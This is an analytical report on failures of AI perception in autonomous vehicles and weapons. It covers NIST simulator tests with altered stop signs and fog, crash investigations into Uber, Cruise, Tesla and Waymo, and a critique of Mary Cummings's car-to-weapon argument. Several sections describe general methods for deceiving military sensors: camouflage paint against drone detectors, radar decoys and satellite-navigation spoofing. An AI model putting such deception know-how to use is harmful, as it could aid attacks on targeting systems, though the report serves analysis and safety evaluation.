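Deception and bad weather can occur together, but few studies test both at once. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, tested both in a driving simulator at NIST, the US standards institute. A simulated car approached a stop sign at 30 miles per hour (48 km/h) while five recognition networks were used to detect the sign. To stop in time, the car had to recognise the sign from 25.55 metres away, and the researchers required an average confidence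 of 0.75 at that distance.

With a normal sign in clear weather, the networks' confidence passed 0.75 well before the stopping distance. When the researchers changed the sign's contrast, texture and colour, average confidence at the stopping distance was about 0.40. A low sun directly behind the sign made no difference at that distance. In dense fog with a low sun, average confidence fell to about 0.02 and reached 0.75 only at 11 to 12 metres, far too late to stop.

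The published cases don't include an unaltered sign in the same fog, so we can't tell whether fog multiplied the effect of the alteration. The nearest comparison is a normal sign partly behind a tree, in heavy rain and somewhat thinner fog, where confidence reached 0.70. This suggests that weather alone does not explain the 0.02, though the difference in fog could account for part of it. The simulator sets fog density as a percentage, not as visibility in metres. The networks were also trained on ordinary photographs, and the simulator's pictures are not photorealistic.

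The five networks sometimes agreed when they were wrong. In clear weather, at about 32 metres from the altered sign, all five had low confidence, averaging about 0.15. The same thing happened on a real road, where a person stood in front of an unaltered sign. At 25 miles per hour, all five networks missed the sign until the car was too close to stop in time. A system that warns only when the networks disagree would have given no warning in either case.

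### False signals to radar and satellite navigation

Radio waves can deceive radar and satellite receivers much as paint can deceive cameras. A transmitter can record a radar pulse and send it back late, deliberately creating a ghost like those over Iraq. A folded metal reflector the size of a hand can return as strong an echo as a car, so a cheap decoy can look like a real target on radar. Radars can change their pulses unpredictably so that a recording of an old pulse no longer matches, but this doesn't expose the reflector, because it sends back each new pulse unchanged.

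In 2013 Humphreys's group used false satellite signals to draw a 65-metre yacht off course while its instruments showed it on the right track. Military receivers can use encrypted signals, which are much harder to imitate. A drone can also compare the satellite position with its measured movements and with the ground below. A sudden jump in the satellite position reveals the deception, but a slow drift can look like an error in the drone's motion measurements.

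### Hiding and decoys call for opposite defences

Thermal cameras can help counter deceptive paint. Defense Express says that exterior paint would not affect them, which is broadly true for a truck with a hot engine. But a parked truck cools down, black stripes warm up more in the sun than white ones, and some paints reduce a vehicle's heat signature. A decoy can also carry a heater to imitate the heat of a real vehicle.

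Adding a sensor helps against both kinds of deception, but each kind requires a different rule for combining the sensors' results. Suppose paint hides a truck from the ordinary camera in 60% of encounters, while the thermal camera misses it in 10%. Suppose also that a cold decoy fools the ordinary camera 90% of the time and the thermal camera 10%. If the errors are independent, the two rules from the section on StormBreaker give these results.

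| Rule | Painted trucks missed | Decoys attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a target if either sensor reports it | 6% | 91% |
| Accept a target only if both sensors report it | 64% | 9% |

An enemy who uses both paint and decoys can exploit whichever rule the weapon follows. Software that weighs the evidence from each sensor can find a better compromise, but setting the weights requires realistic examples of the deception. The software still fails when one condition blinds both sensors.

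Woo and Lee also recommend checking that detections are consistent over time. If a patch hid a car in 70% of frames and each frame were independent, the car would escape detection in all of ten successive frames only 3% of the time. The true benefit is smaller because the patch looks almost the same in each frame, so the frames are far from independent. Software can also look for the patch and remove it from the image. Woo and Lee cite a comparison by Zheng and colleagues, which found that accuracy in locating patches poorly predicts how well the vehicle is then detected.

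Retraining has the best published measurement of these defences, and it recovered less than half of the loss. When software has to search by itself, the hiding side currently seems to have the advantage, and nets and branches seem a better choice than calculated patterns. Paint meant only for software helps little when a person selects the target.

### Fog does not learn

Unlike the weather, an enemy can adapt to a detector. Engineers can measure how well a detector performs at each level of visibility, and the results stay valid until the software or the sensor changes. An enemy, however, looks for the conditions in which the detector performs worst. Suppose a detector fails on 1% of the appearances a truck can have. If the trucks' appearances are random, about one in a hundred escapes detection, but an enemy that discovers one of those appearances can give it to the whole fleet.

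How long this lasts depends on the pace of each side. If a new pattern protects trucks fully until the drones' software has been updated, and not at all afterwards,

share of time protected = time to update / time between repaintings

as long as the update comes first. With an update after three weeks and new paint every twelve, the trucks have protection for a quarter of the time, and a one-week update cuts that to a twelfth. Ukraine can copy one retrained network to every drone of a given type, while Russia has to repaint each truck, so this race favours the drones. Russia also gets poor feedback, since a burnt truck doesn't show whether software or a pilot found it. A drone captured intact would change that, because Russian engineers could try patterns on its network until one worked.

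Retraining networks to recognise repainted vehicles puts civilians at risk. Geert De Cubber, who works on autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that a network trained on military buses should not generalise to school buses. To keep up with changing paint, developers have to teach the network to ignore colour and markings and rely on a truck's shape, which civilian lorries share. The Ukrainian drones search for targets on roads used by both military and civilian trucks.

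## Road crashes in which automated vehicles misread what was ahead

Investigators have published far more about the failures of automated vehicles than armed forces have about those of their weapons, though nobody was trying to deceive the cars in this section. In 2018 an Uber test car detected a woman crossing the road 5.6 seconds before it killed her, which was enough time to stop. Its radar and laser scanner had worked, but its software kept relabelling her and lost track of where she was going. In several later cases, the sensors also detected the hazard and the error came afterwards. The main exception is a group of Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust, where the cameras captured too little information.

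Two US agencies produce most of the evidence on these crashes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and publishes their causes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles and can demand data from manufacturers and order recalls. A recall of driving software usually means an update sent over a network. The engineer Mary Cummings draws conclusions about weapons from crash statistics for whole fleets, but these statistics measure how often cars crash, not why.

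The crashes below involve two kinds of failure. In a perception failure, the software's description of the scene is wrong. In a planning failure, the description is good enough but the software chooses a bad action, which better sensors would not prevent.

### Uber, Tempe, 2018: 5.6 seconds of warning

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software struck Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. The road was dry and had street lighting. The car carried a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. This account comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

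| Seconds before impact | Software's label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (from lidar) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown, alternating | Alternating between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
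| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian. That alone need not have been fatal, because a car should also avoid a bicycle or an unknown object. The software did more harm by treating her as a new object each time the label changed and discarding her earlier positions. Calculating speed from lidar takes at least two positions, so after every change the software could not detect that she was moving. It treated unknown objects as stationary. If a label lasted long enough to give her a direction, the software also used the typical behaviour of such objects to predict her path, and a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane usually follows the lane.

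She was walking steadily across the lanes. At a typical walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, she would have covered about 3.6 metres, roughly the width of a lane, between the first lidar detection and the first "bicycle" label. A tracker that kept her earlier positions regardless of the label would have had ample data on her movement.

The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h). Uber had limited its automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and required the braking to build up gradually. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop. It was still some 48 metres from the point of impact 2.6 seconds before the crash, so a correct prediction even then could have prevented it.

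Uber's software placed the pedestrian in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to stop within its braking limits. It then suppressed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do. Uber wanted to prevent false alarms from causing needless hard braking, and to give the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. When the second ended, the software sounded a warning and planned a gentle slowdown, because Uber had not allowed it to brake hard merely to soften a collision. The car hit her at 39 mph.

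The suppressed braking probably mattered less than the lost tracks, though it is the best-known detail of the case. Even if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within Uber's limits on how quickly braking could build up, it would have hit the pedestrian at about 35 mph.

Volvo's emergency braking might have done better, but the car switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving. One reason was that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, a problem much like the one between Patriot radars. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. Volvo's braking system avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real result might have been worse.

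The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had been looking down towards her phone for five of the last six seconds before the crash. The agency listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing causes. That ranking makes sense for a test car, whose software everyone expected to make mistakes. But Uber had left a bored person to correct those mistakes within seconds, a task Hawley thinks people do very badly.

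The software failed mainly at classifying and tracking Herzberg, and a planning rule then removed the last chance to brake. Testing could certainly have found the failure. The NTSB concluded that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", and it would have been easy to move a dummy and a bicycle across a test track at night. Driving more miles was a poor substitute, since Uber's cars had already covered that test route about 50,000 times. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's track when its label changes. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB the new version would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before impact. But a developer who knows exactly what went wrong can make software pass that one case, which is little evidence that it will handle a different one.

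### Cruise, San Francisco, 2023: a woman under the car

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It struck her and stopped, then drove on, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Exponent identified three errors, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The software failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her and misjudged the car's own position. It classified the crash as a side collision, so the car tried to pull over and clear the lane, which is a sensible response to that kind of collision.

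Exponent found that a wide-angle camera on the car's left side had the woman's feet and lower legs in view from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them, possibly because legs sticking out from under a car look little like the upright people in ordinary training pictures.

A human driver would have worked out that the woman was under the Cruise car without seeing her, because a person who falls in front of a car and doesn't reappear is probably under it. Software can infer this only if it keeps a record of objects that have gone out of view. Uber's software lost its record of Herzberg's earlier movement when it reclassified her, and Cruise's lost the woman when most of her body dropped below the sensors' view. In both cases, earlier sensor data would have corrected the later error.

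This was a failure of perception, since the car's plan would have been reasonable if its description of the scene had been right. It was also an edge case. When Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023, it estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might occur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles, so ordinary test driving would be very unlikely to produce one.

Testers could have produced this failure on a track in an afternoon by laying a dummy against the bumper, as if the car had just hit a person, and seeing whether the car moved. They would not have had to imagine the Nissan's part in the crash. Edge cases often look impossible to foresee because people describe the whole chain of events rather than the dangerous part, which is simple.

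Cruise could also have avoided the need for good perception by making its cars stay put after any collision until a person had checked. But a stationary car is a hazard in fast traffic. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in the US involving Teslas that were standing still in live lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons from the public reports, so outsiders cannot tell whether the cars had stopped because of a perception error.

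The public knows the Cruise sequence in such detail partly because the company could no longer control what was disclosed about it. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, stating among other reasons that the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. The independent investigation came later.

### Tesla: cameras in glare, fog and dust

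Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. It relies only on cameras. Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and added software meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver.

NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in October 2024 after four reported crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. By March 2026 it had identified nine such crashes, including one in which the car killed a pedestrian. NHTSA concluded in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) that in the crashes it had reviewed, the system had not detected common conditions that impaired its view, or had given no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes in which FSD had also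 lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

An alert at the last moment is almost useless. A driver at 60 mph (97 km/h) who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared travels about 92 metres before stopping. A warning one second before impact leaves 27 metres, which the car covers before the driver touches the brake.

NHTSA therefore defines the suspected defect as the failure to detect the degraded view and warn the driver, rather than the lack of radar. The cameras missed the hazard, and the software failed to detect that their view was degraded. The second failure is hard to avoid when the check relies on the same cameras, because an empty road and a road hidden by fog can both produce an image with no vehicles in it.

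Radar might have helped in some of these crashes, because it copes well with all three conditions and is good at following a moving vehicle ahead, which FSD lost in several of them. It is less clear that radar would have saved the pedestrian, because a person returns a much weaker echo than a car. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argues that conflicting sensor readings create ambiguity for the software, and that this is a greater risk than having a single kind of sensor. He has a point if the software brakes whenever either sensor detects something, because the false alarms from both then add up. But a disagreement between radar and camera is also a sign that one of them is failing, and a car with only cameras lacks that warning. Having several kinds of sensor does not guarantee safety either, since the car in the Uber crash had every sensor Tesla gave up and still failed.

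Automated vehicles can also brake for hazards that aren't there. On 2 July 2026 NHTSA closed a separate investigation into unexpected braking by 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). The same day, it sent Tesla a long list of questions about the low-visibility crashes, including which changes Tesla had made to reduce false braking in poor visibility and whether those changes had led to more missed hazards.

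In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks Tesla for the greatest distance at which its FSD system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, with the visibility or fog density for each figure. The agency also asks for everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", and why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It quotes Musk's public statement that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" and asks whether such claims match the system's tested abilities.

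Tesla began developing an improved degradation detector on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. It also says that it can now read the camera's raw light counts directly and that this eliminates the problem with glare. In March, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released that change or to which cars.

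The nine crashes can't be converted into a failure rate, because nobody has published how many miles FSD drives in fog or glare. Nine is very few for a fleet that NHTSA (2026) estimates at 3,203,754 vehicles, but Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA thinks this could have led to under-reporting. The count also leaves out cases in which the driver took over in time to avoid a crash.

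The investigation is in engineering analysis, the stage at which NHTSA decides whether to seek a recall. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. The case still seemed to be open on 5 December, when *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026) described it without mentioning a recall, but that article is AI-generated, so it is weak evidence. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three further deaths from federal records. Those records are too heavily redacted to show what kind of failure, if any, was involved.

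Testing could have found this weakness more easily than the ones at Uber and Cruise. NHTSA calls low sun, fog and dust "relatively common during vehicle operation", and a test team can drive towards the sunset on any clear evening. Tesla's answers to the agency's questions should show whether it ran such tests and what it found.

### Waymo: seen, and driven into anyway

Waymo runs driverless taxis with cameras, radar and lidar. Its recalls are useful because the company has to describe each fault.

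| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | Kind of failure | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chains and gates, May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit thin barriers | Probably perceiving | Software, in all cars by 26 December 2024 |
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Stopped, then moved off too soon | Planning | Software, 5 to 17 November 2025 |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for deep water but did not stop | Planning | Limits on where and when cars drive; final fix still in development in May |
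| Freeway roadworks, July 2026 | 3,871 | Drove into closed lanes | Both | Software, 16 to 29 June 2026 |

Insurance Journal (2025) reports 16 collisions with the barriers between 2022 and late 2024, none with injuries. Chains are hard for lidar to detect. If the scan lines are 0.2 degrees apart, they are about 10 centimetres apart at 30 metres, and a level chain 2 centimetres thick lies in the path of a line only about one time in five. A sagging chain crosses more lines, but each crossing adds only a point or two, and software that filters out stray points may discard them. Such misses would explain the collisions, though it is unclear from the published recall documents whether the cars failed to detect the barriers or detected them and misjudged them.

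Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* states that the company had internally identified collisions with chains and gates as an area for improvement before NHTSA began asking about them. Nine more occurred between February and December 2024, while Waymo was rolling out its improvements.

In the clearest planning failure, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas, on 20 April 2026. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". Perception was still part of the problem, because cameras and lidar detect the surface of water but not its depth. But the software had already flagged the danger, and with the depth unknown, stopping was the safe choice. As a first remedy, Waymo left the software unchanged and barred its cars from faster roads at times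 and places with a high risk of flooding, as The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) also reported. This remedy depends on accurate weather forecasts and maps.

US drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. Waymo's cars stopped or slowed down, but some then drove on. Waymo had programmed them to avoid getting in the way of buses. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this feature had caused no such trouble until a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting car was blocking the bus and moved the car out of the way. The cars had detected the buses, but a wrong prediction triggered the rule against blocking them, which should have had lower priority than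 the rule to stop.

A fault like this shows that a test result may not hold after the software changes. The feature was old and had presumably passed its tests, and the engineers who changed the prediction method had no obvious reason to think about school buses. Only repeating the old tests on the new release could have caught the fault. Waymo's engineers found the cause within weeks by investigating why the number of such events had risen on public roads.

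The fix did not stop Waymo's cars from illegally passing school buses. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025) reports that the Austin school district had documented 19 illegal passings by late November. CBT News reports that the district counted five in November and another on 1 December, after Waymo's updates. Some of the five may have involved cars still waiting for the new software, but every car had it by 17 November, before the December passing.

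On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus in clear daylight before any other vehicle had, according to the NTSB's preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Engineers often recommend that an automated vehicle stop when uncertain and ask a person. This car did so, but the person gave the wrong answer, and the NTSB has not yet explained why.

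In the roadworks cases, the two kinds of failure are hard to separate. Six Waymos in Phoenix failed to recognise signs that a freeway ramp was closed, five of them on the same day. In the San Francisco area, seven drove between cones into closed lanes on 18 May 2026. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the errors to failing to recognise the roadworks, putting the avoidance of other hazards first, or both. Cars running the same program will all make the same mistake when they meet the same scene, while seven human drivers rarely do so on the same day unless the signs are bad. Waymo took its cars off the freeways until it had a fix, which an operator can do only if the cars send back data on what happened.

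### Reflective clothing and automatic braking

Crash investigations work backwards from a failure that usually has several possible causes, while a controlled test changes one thing at a time. In a study published in January 2025, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, drove three 2023 car models towards an adult-sized dummy at night and varied the dummy's clothes and the street lighting. All three had automatic emergency braking meant to recognise pedestrians.

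According to Streetsblog USA's *Alarming Report Shows that Two Auto-Braking Systems Can't See People* (2025), the Honda CR-V and the Mazda CX-5 hit the dummy every time it wore reflective strips, whatever the lighting. The Honda also hit it every time it wore a reflective jacket. The Subaru Forester stopped in every trial except one with the strips under dim street lighting of 10 lux, when it still slowed by more than 80%. David Kidd, a senior researcher at the institute, said it was surprising that the Honda and the Mazda "didn't respond at all" to the strips on the dummy's joints and limbs.

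Road workers and emergency crews wear such strips so that drivers will notice them at night. Drivers readily recognize moving bright bands on arms and legs as a person, but a network trained mostly on people in ordinary clothes may not, just as it may not recognize the stripes on Russian trucks. The test shows that the clothing made the difference but not how. The reflected headlights might also have overexposed the camera image around the dummy.

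This was a failure to perceive, and an earlier test by the same institute had missed it. The CR-V had earned an "advanced" rating for avoiding pedestrians at night, one grade below the Forester's "superior", according to Carrier Management (2025). The dummies in those tests always wore black shirts and blue trousers. The rating was correct for that outfit, but a buyer could easily have taken it to cover pedestrians in general.

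The Forester's results show that the task was possible with 2023 technology. As with the detectors that Li and colleagues mapped, one car's result was a poor predictor of another's, and each result applies only to the software the car had at the time.

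## Mary Cummings's argument from driverless cars to weapons

Armed forces rarely publish their weapons' failures, but operators of driverless cars in the US must report crashes to a federal regulator. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, argues that the crash record can therefore show how AI in weapons is likely to fail. Cars and weapons share methods and weaknesses. But her main figures show each category's share of crashes, not how often the cars crash, and Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers. The evidence for her largest category, crashes that may result from braking for obstacles that don't exist, is indirect.

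Mary Cummings flew fighters for the US Navy and now directs a robotics centre at George Mason University. She wrote the paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a foundation that the Swiss government supports, with some funding from the US Office of Naval Research. She bases her argument on the neural networks that driverless cars use to recognise objects and predict what will happen next. On the road, these networks detect things that aren't there and handle unfamiliar situations badly, and developers discovered the most troublesome failures only after deployment. She expects weapons that use such networks to fail in the same ways, with worse consequences and too little time for a person to intervene. By her account, most AI in weapons still follows hand-written rules, so the experience with driverless cars is better evidence about weapons now arriving, such as Russia's V2U drone,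 than about a system like Patriot.

### The 2023 crash breakdown

Cummings sorts California's driverless-car crashes of 2023 into four categories.

| Category | Share | Her examples |
|---|---|---|
| Possible false detections | 50% | A car brakes for nothing and the driver behind hits it |
| Unexpected actions by others | 33% | The woman thrown in front of a Cruise taxi |
| Missed detections | 10% | Waymos that ran into poles and gates |
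| Planning mistakes | 7% | Unsafe paths around cyclists |

The figures come from a 2024 study by Cummings and Bauchwitz, based on the reports that companies file with NHTSA. The Geneva paper doesn't repeat the study's sample size or its rules for sorting crashes, but the sample size can be roughly estimated from other data. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the insurer-funded institute IIHS, counted 224 crashes on public roads nationwide in 2023. About two-thirds of the crashes it counted from 2021 to 2024 happened in San Francisco and Los Angeles, which suggests around 150 for California in 2023. With 150 crashes, the 50% could plausibly be anything from 42% to 58%, and the 7% would be about ten crashes.

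The breakdown may also describe Cruise's software more than any now on the road. In 2023, 54 crashes involving a driverless Cruise or Waymo were serious enough to report to the police. Cruise was involved in 38 of them, and it stopped driverless operations that October.

Some of Cummings's classifications are also debatable. She treats unexpected actions by others as a planning problem, but the consultants who examined the Cruise crash traced it to perception errors. She says the car "forgot" the woman because computer vision has no memory, which is true of a detector that processes one image at a time but not of a tracker.

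### Struck from behind

Cummings infers false detections from the large share of driverless-car crashes in which another driver hits the car from behind. She compares that share, 50%, with around 30% for human drivers, citing a study by Goodall. But *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates* (Goodall, 2021) gives 32% as the share of all US crashes that are rear-end collisions, and each of those has a striking driver as well as a struck one. In the data that Teoh and colleagues used, human drivers were struck from behind in only 11% of their crashes on city streets. Measured this way, the driverless share looks even more unusual than Cummings suggests.

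However, one type of crash can make up a larger share of the total because other crashes become rarer. In the figures below, Waymo compares its injury crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance.

| Injury crashes | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 |
| At intersections, between vehicles | 404 | 15 |
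| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| All types, including others | 1,024 | 183 |
| Front to rear, as a share of all | 17% | 48% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's total, close to Cummings's 50%, but Waymo had only 88 of them, about half the 169 expected of human drivers. That is roughly what would happen if Waymos almost never hit the car in front but other drivers hit them from behind as often as they hit anyone else. Human drivers in Waymo's place would have hit the car in front in about half of the 169 crashes and been hit from behind in the rest. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymos hit the car in front 91% less often than human drivers did. Reducing the first half by 91% and leaving the second unchanged gives 92 crashes, close to Waymo's 88.

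Teoh and colleagues also measured how often vehicles were struck. Waymo's rate was 0.26 per million miles, 40% lower than the human rate of 0.43, though the data are also compatible with no difference. Even if all 13 of Waymo's crashes of this kind had followed a false detection, that would be one in almost four million miles. Waymo is therefore unlikely to have a large problem with phantom braking, at least of the kind that ends in a serious crash.

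Earlier automated cars did worse. In California between 2014 and early 2020, other vehicles hit them from behind 17.2 times per million miles, counting even the slightest contact, compared with 3.6 times for human drivers. Goodall found that part of the difference came from where the cars drove, since the human rate was about 7 in urban and commercial districts. Automated cars were not struck significantly more often than human-driven ones in such districts while moving, but while stopped they were struck about five times as often as human-driven cars in commercial districts. Goodall concluded that where and when the cars stopped, such as halting fully before turning right on red, was a more likely cause than how hard they braked.

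This explanation fits Waymo better than Cruise, because Waymo's cars had stopped in 79% of the crashes in which they were struck from behind, and Cruise's in only 30%. It may also be out of date. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that in rear-end collisions from 2021 to 2024, 52% of driverless cars were standing still at impact, compared with 65% of human-driven cars. Sudden braking may therefore have caused some of these crashes, and a car standing still may also have stopped for something that wasn't there.

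Sometimes the reason for slowing is clear. In one crash report to NHTSA, a Waymo was slowing for a red light when another car hit it in May 2025. In another, from May 2026, the Waymo was slowing for a queue. But operators write these reports themselves. To settle the question, researchers would need the car's own records from each crash: the object the software reported, the video of the same moment, how hard the car braked and how closely the other driver was following. They would also need to know how often cars brake for nothing without being hit, because a false detection on an empty street produces no crash report.

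### Driverless cars against human drivers

Waymo says its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer that seriously injured or killed someone (3 instead of an expected 58). The company chose the methods, but an independent study by Teoh and colleagues also found fewer crashes. They read the report of every crash and counted those that a reasonable person would have told the police about. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 64 such crashes, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but Waymo had only two such crashes there.

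Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, which covered 25.3 million Waymo miles and found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries.

The exact percentages depend on the human crash rate used for comparison. Waymo puts it at 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.49. Waymo adds an estimate of the crashes that people don't report, and gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive most. Without the estimate of unreported crashes, Waymo's 82% figure would fall to about 74%.

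Empty cars also make the injury figures look better. Nearly half of the Waymos in the IIHS sample had nobody inside. In Jang's data, 28% of driverless cars' crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of human drivers' crashes. When the driverless car had passengers, 44% of crashes injured someone, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap with human drivers. This doesn't affect the 68% figure, which counts crashes of every severity.

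Quartz (2026) also reports criticisms that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, and that the worst crashes are too rare to compare. Human drivers in the IIHS study had a fatal crash about once in 45 million miles, so 50 million miles without one is weak evidence. The study also covers only one company. "On a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers," the institute's president said in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

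With enough data, several kinds of sensor and cautious driving, Waymo has built a dependable system out of networks that make strange mistakes. Its low crash rate weakens the inference that these networks are less reliable than people because they make such mistakes. It doesn't disprove Cummings's main point, since a car can be safer than a person on average and still fail in ways no person would.

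### How much do people help the cars?

Cummings rejects such comparisons, writing that claims of AI driving better than humans are false because "all self-driving is human-assisted driving". Remote staff do help every fleet, but mostly slowly and occasionally. According to Waymo (2026), about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time in February for 3,000 cars that together drove over four million miles a week. That is one assistant for every 43 cars, or about 340 miles of driving for each hour an assistant works, which is too much for anyone to watch closely enough to prevent a collision.

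Waymo told Congress that its remote assistants respond to queries from its cars but do not steer them. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a US team that responds to crashes and other incidents can move a stopped car. TechYes (2026) reports that Tesla's staff have sometimes driven its robotaxis remotely at up to 10 mph.

Cummings has stronger evidence for her claim that the cars depend on this help. She told Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026) that during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymos stopped and blocked traffic while they waited for their remote operators. The help can also be wrong. Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* (2026) reports that one assistant told a Waymo to turn left because the traffic light looked yellow in the delayed video, when it had already turned red.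 All seven companies questioned in a Senate inquiry said their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Senator Markey's office doubts this because of the NTSB's investigation of a Waymo, presumably the one that passed a school bus in Austin after an assistant gave it a wrong answer.

The published crash rates therefore reflect the performance of cars and their remote assistants together. Assistants probably don't prevent many crashes in the last second or two, but they may keep cars out of situations that lead to crashes. A drone whose radio link has been jammed has no such help, so the cars' crash rates could make the drone seem more reliable than it is.

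### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

Driverless cars and autonomous weapons are most alike in their software. The V2U drone reportedly uses a detector from the same YOLO family that researchers test on street scenes, and a network trained on one set of pictures can fail on another, whether it is used to detect buses or launchers. Both technologies also encounter rare situations that nobody tested, and both can give wrong answers with high confidence, as the Air Force's missile-recognition program did. Every copy of the software repeats the same mistake, which is why seven Waymos drove into closed freeway lanes on one day and why a whole salvo of drones could attack the wrong kind of vehicle.

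Other differences affect how far a car's record can predict a weapon's.

| | Driverless car | Weapon | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Normally none | An enemy that looks for weaknesses | Weapons do worse |
| Experience | Millions of miles a week | 54 valid releases in StormBreaker's main trial | Weapons do worse |
| Maps | Detailed and recent | Often old, or of ground that shelling has changed | Weapons do worse |
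| Way out | Can usually stop | A falling bomb cannot | Weapons do worse |
| Surroundings | Crowded streets | Sometimes open sea or empty sky | Weapons may do better |

The biggest difference between driverless cars and autonomous weapons is that weapons face an enemy. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American advocacy group ARI, argues that false inputs, poisoned training data and electronic warfare can turn an army's reliance on autonomy into a weakness. Millions of safe miles among drivers who want to avoid a collision are weak evidence of how a weapon will perform against an opponent who wants its software to fail.

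The lack of a safe stop applies more to bombs than to drones. Axios notes that military drones may fly to a safe area or land by themselves if they lose contact, which is sometimes easier than stopping a car in traffic. Stopping a car isn't always safe. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reports that a Waymo in Arizona stayed in place for more than eight minutes after running over a teenager's foot. An attack drone in its final dive has worse options, because the explosives it carries must land somewhere.

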